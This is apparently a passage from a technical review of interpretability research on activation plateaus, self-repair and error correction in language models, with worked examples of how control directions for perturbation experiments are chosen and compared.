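A straight path between two activations passes through shorter vectors. If A and B have the same length and are at right angles, the midpoint has only 71% of that length, and the direction changes twice as fast there as at the ends. Since the blocks respond mainly to direction, this alone could make the response curve steeper in the middle. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided this problem in *Activation Plateaus* (2025) by rotating from one activation to the other while changing the length evenly. They still found plateaus with a sharp boundary in GPT-2 Large, so the straight path isn't the main cause.

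Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The two 2026 rotation studies did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B when they turned a single activation in a chosen direction, so the earlier exception may reflect the method or the particular model. The effect also depends on the layer. When Janiak and colleagues blended activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

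### Would any good model do this?

Lawrence Chan, another co-author of the theory paper by Hänni and colleagues, doubted that plateaus were much evidence about the theory. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, he argued that the same results would follow from two ordinary assumptions, even in a model without superposition.

The first assumption is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and that correct behaviour rarely depends on small details. In Chan's example, a multiple-choice question follows five worked examples. Replacing these with five others would change the activations slightly but not the right answer. A model that answers well must therefore give similar outputs for similar activations near those that occur on text, but it need not do so near random vectors.

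The second assumption is that the model represents features as directions and reads them with dot products. As in the worked example, a random push then changes each reading much less than a push along that feature's direction. On this view, the experiments mainly confirm that the measurement method works.

Heimersheim agreed that the curves can't show whether a model uses superposition. He had taken superposition for granted and was interested in error correction. But he argued that Chan's first assumption gives a reason to expect a plateau without explaining how the model produces one, and he considered three possibilities:

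- The model's probabilities change, but its answer stays the same because one token was far ahead of the others. Heimersheim thought this unlikely, since KL divergence measures changes in the probabilities even when the top token is the same.
- The final activations change, but the last normalisation or the conversion to probabilities hides it. To check this, he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, and the difference between pushes towards real activations and random pushes disappeared. If the conversion to probabilities had caused the difference, it should have remained.
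- The layers in between shrink the perturbation. The L2 curves pointed to this, because they measure activations before the conversion to probabilities.

Heimersheim concluded that some form of error correction is still needed to explain the results, perhaps something as simple as neurons that respond only above a threshold, but not necessarily the kind Hänni and colleagues describe.

The late-layer check supports his reply less than it seems. He mentioned it in a single sentence, and it concerned the difference between directions, which Lee and Heimersheim later traced largely to a flaw in the comparison. Shinkle and Heimersheim provide better evidence. In GPT-2 Large, they varied both the layer where they changed the activation and the layer where they measured the result. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with more layers in between. A quirk of the final conversion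 would not produce this pattern, because the plateaus already appear in the activations of earlier layers.

Chan's second assumption doesn't explain the shape of the curves either. If later layers only took dot products, a random push would have a small effect that grew steadily with the size of the push. A long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise requires something nonlinear, such as a threshold. His first assumption does fit the shape. It also fits the findings of Janiak and colleagues, since a model has no correct behaviour to preserve before training and gains more as it trains. This assumption would predict plateaus whether or not the model produces them by cleaning up individual features.

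Heimersheim's claim that later layers suppress small disturbances still holds, as does Chan's point that this is not evidence for superposition. *Finding features in transformers* still listed Chan's explanation as an open question in March 2026. Three months later, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* accepted that plateaus might reflect a general robustness learned in training. It bases its argument on differences between directions instead, because general robustness gives no obvious reason for some mixtures of features to be better protected than the features themselves.

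## Which layers and components undo a perturbation

If later layers suppress small perturbations, the MLP blocks are the obvious candidates, because Hänni and colleagues put their noise gates there. Shinkle and Heimersheim traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, to the MLP blocks. Researchers also use terms like "repair" and "correction" for several other effects, which involve different parts of the model and have different implications for features.

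### From one prompt to another in GPT-2 Large

Like Janiak and colleagues, Shinkle and Heimersheim moved the last token's activation in small steps from one prompt to another. Their prompts differed only in the last token, as in "The house was big" and "The house was in". At a later layer, they measured how far each run had got from the first prompt to the second:

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

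A and B are the later activations in the two undisturbed runs, and x is the later activation in a run that starts partway between those two runs. If x is 1 unit from A and 9 units from B, the relative distance d is 0.1. On a plateau, d stays close to 0 or 1.

Each layer flattened the curve a little more, so no single layer produced the plateaus. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, plateaus appeared even late in the model, but early layers sharpened them more than late layers did.

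One experiment compared attention with MLP blocks by freezing one kind at a time, replacing the block's output at each layer with its average over all steps along the path. A frozen block adds the same vector at every step, so any plateau that remains must come from the other blocks. Freezing attention had little effect on the plateaus, but freezing the MLP blocks eliminated them.

GPT-2 Large doesn't seem to depend on attention to produce plateaus, although attention could do so in principle. A head converts its scores for the available tokens into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight stays near 0 while its score is far below the others and near 1 while its score is far above them, so a steadily rising score can produce a flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch.

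Plateaus don't require LayerNorm, the operation GPT-2 uses to normalise activations. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation and then briefly retrained the model to restore its performance. The curves were almost the same. LayerNorm may still sharpen the plateaus in the ordinary model, whose activations become shorter near the boundary, so that a step of a given size changes their direction more.

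The evidence is narrow because it comes from one model, and the figures show an example pair with a plateau next to one without, rather than averages over many pairs.

### Does the difference shrink, or does the boundary stretch?

Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured how steeply the MLP blocks respond along the path. A block's Jacobian is a matrix that gives the local change in each output number per unit of change in each input number. They measured its size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size peaked at the plateau boundary, where more neurons also switched on or off per unit of distance. The peak was narrower in deeper layers.

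Small effects of this kind can build up because slopes roughly multiply from layer to layer. If each layer stretched differences at the boundary by a factor of 1.5, ten layers would stretch them by a factor of about 58.

An MLP block shrinks a perturbation δ only if it has a negative slope along δ. Small MLP slopes inside a plateau therefore don't show that the blocks cancel perturbations there. A block with slopes near zero adds almost the same vector to the residual stream with or without δ, so δ stays in the stream in full. The size of the Jacobian does not show whether the slope along δ is negative.

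A drop in relative distance doesn't show that the model has removed a perturbation either. Suppose the path from A to B is 10 units long, and the model stretches only the middle unit, to 20 units. The whole path is now 29 units long. A point 2 units from A is still 2 units from A, but its relative distance has fallen from 0.2 to 0.07, which makes the curve look flatter.

The freezing experiment therefore shows that MLP blocks produce the plateaus in these examples, but they might do so mainly by pushing the two prompts' activations apart. Evidence of real shrinkage has to come from absolute distances, such as those Finlayson and colleagues used to find compression in larger models. Even with absolute distances, the growing length of the residual stream complicates the comparison.

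The choice of path also limits what the plateaus imply about features. "Big" and "in" differ in many properties, so the boundary between them could involve many features at once. The boundary could come from MLP blocks that gate each feature separately or from blocks that respond to the activation as a whole. Testing for separate gates requires a measure for single directions, such as the channel amplification score, which indicates how strongly an MLP layer acts as a noise gate along a direction.

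The mere existence of a flat region implies even less. Nonaka (2026) points out in a thesis proposal, *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, that in any continuous network, even an untrained one, for any tolerance on the change in output, there is a region around each activation where the output stays within that tolerance. Continuity alone doesn't make this region large, nor does it make the region grow with the number of layers, as Nonaka suggests it does. A network that doubles every difference at each layer is also continuous, but its flat regions shrink with depth. Continuity therefore doesn't explain why plateaus in trained models are so wide.

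### Layers that oppose the layer before

Some models do have the negative slopes that cancellation requires. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, without perturbation. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

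Over about 100,000 tokens, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If both contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart mostly added vectors that were at right angles or pointed partly in the same direction.

Patrawala and colleagues found this opposition in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), most strongly in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it, so it can't explain the plateaus in GPT-2. Like those plateaus, though, the opposition emerges during training and seems to come mostly from MLP blocks. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition 5% of the way through its training but did by 21%. The outputs of MLP blocks tended to oppose those of the attention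 and MLP blocks just before them, while the outputs of different attention blocks tended to agree.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by multiplying the earlier layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something that pointed partly in the same direction, which made up for some of the loss.

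They then used the Jacobian of the whole layer to find out which directions it opposes. Suppose a small push along a direction v changes the layer's output along v by λ times the push. The residual stream then keeps 1 + λ times the push:

- If λ = −1, nothing is left of the push along v.
- If λ = 0, it stays as it was.
- If λ = 0.5, it grows by half.

In 50 cases where adjacent layers clearly opposed each other, Patrawala and colleagues split the earlier layer's contribution into components along directions given by the Jacobian. They looked at the 50 directions with the largest components, which together accounted for at least 15% of the contribution's variance. For these directions, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the opposing layers removed some components almost completely and strengthened others, rather than weakening the whole contribution. In 50 cases without opposition, λ clustered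 around 0.

This is better evidence of cancellation than the size of a Jacobian, but λ measures only the part of the response along v. The layer may also add something in other directions, so a value of −1 could mean that it moves the disturbance into them.

A slope also describes only very small pushes, so it can't reveal a noise gate's threshold. In the scaling experiment, which covers larger changes, the opposition began to weaken when the researchers more than doubled the earlier contribution. A noise gate could cause this, because it cancels a signal only up to its threshold. Normalisation could also cause it, because a block's output settles towards a constant vector once one contribution dominates its input.

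A direction isn't special just because a layer opposes perturbations along it, either. When the researchers decomposed a layer's response in Llama 3.1 8B into 4,096 directions, about 3,000 of them had a negative λ, which indicates opposition.

#### Proposing features and rejecting them

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. In line with this, the opposition occurred more often on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, and became more frequent later in long texts. But the team didn't test this hypothesis directly.

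If the hypothesis is correct, some real features would fail the proposed test for natural features. A noise gate removes weak signals, but a layer that rejects proposals could remove even a strong signal if it doesn't fit the context. If a researcher pushed an activation along the "thousands" direction at that token, later layers might suppress even a large push, although the model uses the feature elsewhere. Results from a single base activation would then be misleading.

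It would also make SAEs harder to interpret. Training an SAE on one layer's activations doesn't separate lasting features from those the next layer removes. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why Templeton and colleagues found that more than half of the active latents were, at best, vaguely related to the text. They also suggest that steering may need such large pushes because the next layer counteracts them. Both are possible explanations for existing results, not tests of the idea.

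### Compensation for a missing component

Older research on "self-repair" removes part of a model instead of adding a vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with that block's output on a different prompt, then measured the logit of the model's top answer, which is the token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

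A block's direct effect on this logit is the amount its own output adds to it. If nothing else changed, removing the block would lower the logit by that amount. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later blocks made up for about 70% of the loss. The amount they made up closely followed the size of the loss. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later blocks' direct effects changed.

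Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that increased their contribution, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lowered it less once the attention layer was removed. Chinchilla 7B compensated even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

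Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. They measured repair as the difference between the expected and the actual drop in the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found repair in several model families, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they removed a head that had increased it.

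Much of this repair may happen because later components stop counteracting the removed one, not because they restore its effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the MLP block stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the repair is 0.7 by this definition. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often behaved like this, but that the neurons differed between prompts.

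Normalisation also undoes part of a perturbation. Removing a head usually shortens the final activation, and the last normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If it scales the activation up by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated very roughly that normalisation alone makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of putting a model into a state that never occurs on real text.

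On a plateau, the later layers keep an added vector from changing their activations much, whereas in self-repair after an ablation they preserve the score of one token, perhaps through a different computation, and may never restore the information that the missing component supplied. McGrath and colleagues left open whether models repair features as well as logits, so the results don't show that any direction is natural. However, the results show that a weak effect on the output is poor evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components may be compensating for its loss. The same may be true of directions.

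### Correction in later text

A model can also recover from a perturbation by changing what it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain topics such as how to calculate probabilities. While a model wrote its answer, they pushed its activations at every token along the direction of an unrelated SAE latent. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B with a latent for body positions. The model began to discuss standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a much better explanation.

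Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, because the off-topic text is enough to prompt it. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of these answers to an unsteered copy of the model, which restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of its corrections. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of its corrections, so the steering made recovery harder.

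Recent text doesn't fully explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In 447 cases, the researchers scored the relevance of steered continuations that followed different kinds of text. The average was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the text the model had written following its correction. Ordinary on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The correction may provide more helpful context than an ordinary passage, or it may activate something inside the model that resists the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues set 26 SAE latents associated with self-correction to zero, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, but the latents were too varied to reveal a clear mechanism.

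This kind of correction doesn't show that later layers cancel the perturbation, because the researchers add the same vector again at each token and the improved answers can still show its influence. The correction also doesn't seem to depend on where the direction comes from. Contrastive directions derived from Wikipedia gave a rate of 3.6%, close to the 3.8% for SAE latents. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a natural feature from another direction that pushes the text off topic.

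### Erased or only hidden?

A small change in the last token's late-layer activation or in the next-token prediction may mean that the layers erased the perturbation, or that it persists somewhere the test doesn't measure.

Attention is one way the effect of a perturbation can persist. Suppose a push at layer 2 has disappeared from the residual stream by layer 30. When the model reads further tokens, their attention blocks can still pick up the perturbation from the layers in between, where it had not yet faded. A test that perturbs the last token and stops at the next prediction would miss this effect.

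Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences in a prompt, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. At every token of that sentence and at every layer, they either set random entries of the attention and MLP outputs to zero (dropout) or added random numbers from a normal distribution (Gaussian noise). Their paper, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, was published by the AI safety organisation LawZero and covers Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

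With a strong enough disturbance, all four models in the main experiments chose the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The two Qwen models reached 100%. The disturbance might simply have made the models more likely to choose that sentence, whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of strengths, the models answered more than 95% of these correctly while still locating the disturbance better than chance. For Qwen3-32B, this range ran from 14% to 58% dropout. For Llama 3.1 8B with noise, it ran only from a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.011.

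Telling the two kinds of disturbance apart was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B seemed able to do it, and it was strongly biased towards the answer "dropout". At the highest strengths in the range, it identified dropout correctly 99.2% of the time but noise only 15.5%. When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified noise correctly 89.6% of the time. After nine labelled examples of each kind, its average accuracy was just over 70%. Qwen3-14B did about as well, while the other two models improved only slightly.

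A perturbation can therefore leave one answer unchanged and still determine another. A researcher who asked only about animals might conclude that the model had removed the perturbation. A researcher who saw a low KL divergence after a single prompt could make the same mistake.

The experiment doesn't show that plateaus work by hiding perturbations, though. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed every layer, including the last, so no later layer could undo the final perturbation. They also perturbed whole sentences, whereas most plateau experiments change one vector at one token. A closer test would be to slightly perturb one token's vector at an early layer, check that the perturbation has faded from the late activations, and then ask the model about it several tokens later.

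A model may also be able to detect and report a perturbation whose direction isn't a feature. The noise was random and different at every token, so the models can't have learned a feature for each of its directions. They may instead have detected something general, such as how unusual the activations were.

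## Comparing one direction with another, and choosing a fair control

Later layers suppress small pushes in every direction, so a single response curve can't show that a direction is natural. In the simplest test, researchers push the same activation by equal amounts along a candidate feature direction and a control direction, and check which response curve leaves the plateau sooner. If the theory is right, the curve for a real feature should leave much sooner, as it did in the worked example with 4,000 dimensions. But other directions would also pass the test if the control were weak enough, and several results from 2024 turned out to depend on the choice of control.

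### Three controls

The easiest control to make is an isotropic random direction. One draws every entry independently from the same normal distribution and rescales the vector to length 1, which makes all directions equally likely. Real activations, however, vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along many others, and training probably puts little pressure on later layers to respond to directions along which their input never varies.

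Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently around zero, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. Later layers use only the first entry, and the plateau breaks when a push changes that entry by 5. An analyst proposes (0.98, 0.20) as a feature. A push along this direction breaks the plateau when its length reaches 5/0.98 ≈ 5.10.

Half of all isotropic directions are more than 45° from the first axis, so the median isotropic push breaks the plateau at 5/cos 45° ≈ 7.07. The candidate looks special compared with this control.

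A covariance-matched direction is drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Here that means drawing the first entry with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1, then rescaling. Half of these directions lie within 5.7° of the first axis. The median push breaks the plateau at 5.02, so the candidate now does slightly worse than the control.

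A random-difference direction is the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen texts, rescaled to length 1. For example, (12, 1) − (−8, 3) = (20, −2), which rescales to (0.995, −0.10).

| Direction | Construction | Example | Push that breaks the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The analyst's proposal | (0.98, 0.20) | 5.10 |
| Isotropic | Equal spread in all directions | (0.71, 0.71) | 7.07 |
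| Covariance-matched | Normal distribution with the spread of real activations | (0.995, 0.10) | 5.02 |
| Random-difference | One real activation minus another | (0.995, −0.10) | 5.02 |

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If nearly all the variation in a 768-dimensional space lies in 20 dimensions, an isotropic direction typically has a component of only √(20/768) ≈ 0.16 in those 20. A push along it must be about six times as long as a push entirely within those 20 to make the same change there. Almost any direction computed from real activations would therefore have a larger effect than such a control, even if the direction is meaningless.

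Covariance-matched and random-difference directions can differ when activations form clusters. Suppose the activations in the example occur only at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The standard deviations are still 10 and 1, so the covariance-matched directions don't change. But the difference between two distinct activations now always lies along one of the axes or one of two diagonals.

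Lee and Heimersheim give a theoretical reason for using differences. If an activation is a constant vector b plus a weighted sum of feature directions, then subtracting one activation from another gives

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ (fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)) dᵢ

The constant b cancels, leaving a mixture of real features. Some have negative weights, which may not correspond to anything the model normally represents.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* averages the differences between many random pairs of texts, because a contrastive direction is also an average over many pairs of prompts. It treats the resulting directions as its most stringent control, on the grounds that they differ from contrastive directions only in not pairing texts by concept. This is nearly true, but the random pairs also come from web text, while the contrastive pairs come from purpose-written prompts. Averaging more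 pairs also makes the result more like a covariance-matched direction, because a sum of many independent random terms approaches a normal distribution.

The control should also turn the activation by the same angle as the candidate, and adding vectors of equal length doesn't guarantee this. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the activation, while a candidate may point partly along it. Adding the candidate then turns the activation less than adding a random vector of the same length, which can make the candidate look weaker than it is. Rotating the activation by the same angle in both cases avoids this.

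### The reconstruction errors that looked too harmful

The choice of control first mattered in a dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE never reconstructs an activation x exactly, so replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ perturbs it by the error x̂ − x. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (March 2024), Gurnee compared these errors with isotropic random perturbations of the same length in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE errors raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random perturbations did, depending on the layer.

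Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening an activation by the same amount without changing its direction had almost no effect. The errors might also have built up over many tokens, because Gurnee had replaced the activation at every position. But when Gurnee replaced only the 32nd token's activation in each text, the KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high as with a random error.

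The result varied by token. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as random vectors, but many did far more. On average, SAEs seemed to leave out information the model needs. Their training penalises only the length of an error, so nothing in the objective prevents this.

Gurnee also suggested a less interesting explanation, that the random vectors were too harmless. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but mostly stay within 500 of them, and the rest barely affect the model's output. About half of a random vector's squared length is then wasted on dimensions that hardly matter. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the push, so an SAE error confined to the 500 used dimensions would cause about twice as much KL divergence as a random vector of the same length. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would mean that GPT-2 small uses only about 170 of its 768 dimensions.

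A few weeks later, Jack Lindsey reported a more encouraging result for SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On texts where a latent was active, he multiplied its coefficient by 0 or by 2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. These changes had more effect than control perturbations of similar size, so he concluded that SAE latents are "high-leverage 'levers'" on the output.

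Lindsey conceded that isotropic noise is arguably a weak baseline, since SAE directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter. He also tried a stronger control. The experiment provides little evidence about plateaus, because the model had only one layer left after the perturbation in which to correct it.

Setting a latent to zero did much more harm than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same amount. This fits the staircase function of Hänni and colleagues, because lowering a reading from 1 to 0 crosses the threshold and raising it from 1 to 2 does not. But removing information the model needs would also do more harm than exaggerating it, even without a threshold.

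### How the better control changed the results

Later in 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed GPT-2 activations towards other real activations and, as a control, towards random activations with the same mean and covariance. They expected pushes towards real activations to leave the plateau sooner, because the difference between two real activations should involve only a couple of hundred features, while a random push would spread over far more. Their plotted curves matched this expectation, although the two groups were less distinct when they recorded only the angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5.

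Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this design. A push from a base activation x towards a target t goes along t − x, so it removes some of x as well as adding some of t. If x and t both have length 10 and are at right angles, t − x has length 14.1, so a push of length 5 adds 35% of t and subtracts 35% of x. A push along an SAE latent does not generally subtract the base activation, so comparing it with a control that does would be unfair.

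To separate these effects, Lee and Heimersheim compared five directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

- an isotropic random direction
- from x towards a covariance-matched random activation
- the difference between two covariance-matched random activations
- from x towards another real activation
- the difference between two other real activations

The pushes were up to 101 long, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations at this layer. Directions that subtracted x affected the output more than those that didn't. Among the directions that didn't subtract x, differences between random activations had clearly more effect than isotropic directions and about as much as differences between real activations, so the apparent advantage of real activations had almost disappeared.

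Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result, which these baseline effects might largely explain. They may not explain all of it, because Heimersheim and Mendel saw the same ordering when they rotated activations at a fixed length. A rotation discards any part of t − x that lies along x and weakens x equally for every direction, so the subtraction can't favour one target over another. Lee and Heimersheim only added vectors. They also averaged over many tokens, which can hide differences in where individual curves break. The 2024 finding is therefore unconfirmed, but the later experiment doesn't fully refute it.

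The new controls largely removed Gurnee's anomaly. Lee and Heimersheim repeated his comparison and again found that SAE reconstructions did far more harm than isotropic noise. But differences between two random or two real activations did roughly as much harm as the reconstructions. At layer 6, the match was close for SAEs with very different levels of sparsity. At other layers, the reconstructions were sometimes more harmful than the new controls and sometimes less. In a longer post on the experiment (2024), Lee leaves open whether the SAEs, the control or the layers are responsible.

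Even these controls don't fully imitate SAE errors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. An SAE error therefore depends on the activation it came from, whereas these controls use directions chosen without regard to it. At layer 6, SAE errors are about as harmful as other realistic perturbations, but they may do harm in a different way.

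### Pushing along single SAE latents

Lee and Heimersheim also tested individual latents that fire on some texts but were inactive in the text at hand, the case where the theory predicts a threshold. Every type of SAE latent they tested had more effect than isotropic directions. The result against covariance-matched differences depended on how the SAE had been trained and on its L0, the average number of latents active per token. Latents from sparser SAEs, which have a lower L0, had more effect.

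Lee points out that the latents of sparser SAEs may simply align better with the directions along which activations vary most, which could explain the SAEs' results even if the latents are no closer to the model's own features. A covariance-matched control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the spread of the control directions as a group and not the variance along each candidate direction. If a single axis accounts for 20% of the total variance, a covariance-matched direction typically has a component of about √0.2 ≈ 0.45 along it. A latent that lies exactly on that axis has a component of 1 and could beat the control for this reason alone. A stricter control would compare each latent with random directions along which activations vary by the same amount.

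Another comparison involved end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the model's output the same when their reconstruction replaces the activation, rather than only to minimise the length of the error. With about 30 active latents per token, latents from these SAEs had less effect than latents from an ordinary SAE, although one would expect their training to make them especially important to the output. A variant that also had to reproduce the activations of later layers came closer to the ordinary SAE, especially for long pushes.

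Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents have less effect because their directions are more isotropic. The training objective allows a large reconstruction error as long as the model's output stays the same, so the SAE can use dimensions that have little effect on the output. When they pushed activations along the reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs, the response stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. A long plateau can therefore result from how an SAE was trained.

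Comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair either, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents. These experiments show that the shape of the activation data can produce results like Lindsey's, in which latents beat a random control. They don't settle whether SAE latents are natural features.

### Contrastive directions break the plateau sooner

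*Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports a much larger difference between directions. It compares contrastive directions, SAE latents and random-difference directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The contrastive directions represent changes from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female. The researchers built each one from 30 matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" and its Mandarin translation.

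They then took ten new prompts from the first class and rotated the last token's activation towards the second class. They did this at the earliest layer for which they had SAEs, which was layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. They measured the L2 distance from the undisturbed run at the second-to-last layer.

In every combination of model and concept tested, the contrastive direction left the plateau at a much smaller angle than the random-difference directions. In most cases, SAE latents behaved like the random-difference directions. This was a harder test than Lindsey's because the control, like the contrastive direction, came from real activations.

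For each prompt, the main comparison used ten of its most active latents. This could have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since strengthening an active feature doesn't take it across the threshold from off to on. But the researchers got similar results with latents chosen at random and with latents that respond to the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents on English prompts, so this choice doesn't seem to explain the weak response of SAE latents.

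Several further checks used the change from English to Mandarin in Gemma. The contrastive direction still stood out when the researchers:

- added vectors instead of rotating the activation
- measured KL divergence or the change in angle instead of L2 distance
- perturbed layer 8 instead of layer 2, which made the plateaus weaker

The response curves also matched changes in the model's output. When the researchers steered Qwen from English towards Mandarin, the output began to change at about the angle where the response curve left zero. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80%, at a rotation of about 20°, and the response curve peaked at a similar angle. Steering success depended somewhat on the prompt and the concept, but the match suggests that the end of the plateau is where the perturbation begins to affect the text, and not just an artefact of L2 distance.

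The poor results for SAE latents fit the finding of Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs with partly random components score nearly as well as trained ones. Latents may still be better than random directions in some respects. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later found that Gemma's most active latents break the plateau more easily than mixtures of them do, whereas the random controls did not show this pattern.

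#### Sooner, or just stronger?

A direction can pass a fixed threshold sooner because its plateau is shorter or because its response is larger after the plateau. Suppose the responses to two directions stay at zero up to 10° and then rise linearly, one to 100 and the other to 20 at 30°. With a threshold of 10, the first direction passes at 12° and the second at 20°, although both plateaus end at 10°.

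The choice of concept can affect how sensitive a direction appears. Switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every likely next token, so we would expect a large response once the perturbation is big enough. A natural feature with a subtler effect might look much less sensitive. Researchers can reduce the problem by plotting whole response curves, as *Finding features in transformers* does, or by setting the threshold relative to each direction's largest response.

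In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried the same threshold for all directions, but the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive ones passed it at tiny angles. They then used a separate threshold for each pair of directions, based on the smaller of the two maximum responses. This works for comparing two directions with their own mixtures, but it doesn't give a common scale for ranking all candidates by sensitivity.

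### Moving towards a reference activation

A control can match a candidate in length and covariance and still move the activation somewhere different. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording but may get wrong when they are reworded. For 72 rewordings that made Qwen3-32B fail, they took the last token's activation after layer 54 of 64 and moved it halfway towards the activation for the original wording. This corrected 51.4% of the answers. Isotropic pushes of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random pushes at right angles to the correction 1.6%.

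The correction clearly works better than an arbitrary push of the same size. Part of its advantage could be simple geometry, however. If an activation is at distance D from a reference activation, and we push it by length L at an angle φ to the line between them, the new distance is

√(D² + L² − 2DL cos φ)

Two pushes of equal length can leave an activation at very different distances from the reference. A push straight towards the reference reduces the distance more than any other push of the same size. If the activation starts 10 units away, a direct push of 5 units reduces the distance to 5, while a push of the same length at 60° to that direction reduces it to 8.7. A push at right angles increases it to 11.2, and a random push is nearly always close to this case in a space with thousands of dimensions.

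Hu and colleagues removed this difference in another experiment by using mirror images. They split a push into a part along the line to the reference and a part at right angles to it, then reversed only the second part. If the reference lies along (1, 0), the mirror image of (0.8, 0.6) is (0.8, −0.6). Both pushes have the same length and bring the activation equally close to the reference.

They applied this control to 48 rewordings in Gemma 4 31B, half of which had led to wrong answers. At layer 38, they pushed each activation along corrections borrowed from other questions and along the mirror images of those corrections. They then ran the model to layer 45 and measured how far the resulting activation was from the original wording's activation.

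Corrections from real text did worse than their mirror images, whereas they should have done better if they had a special stabilising effect. When the borrowed correction came from a different kind of rewording, the mirror image reduced the distance at layer 45 by 1.50 more on average and did better in 38 of the 48 cases. Neither kind of push corrected many answers. On the questions the model had got wrong, the borrowed corrections from other kinds of rewording succeeded in 5 of 96 trials and their mirror images in 3.

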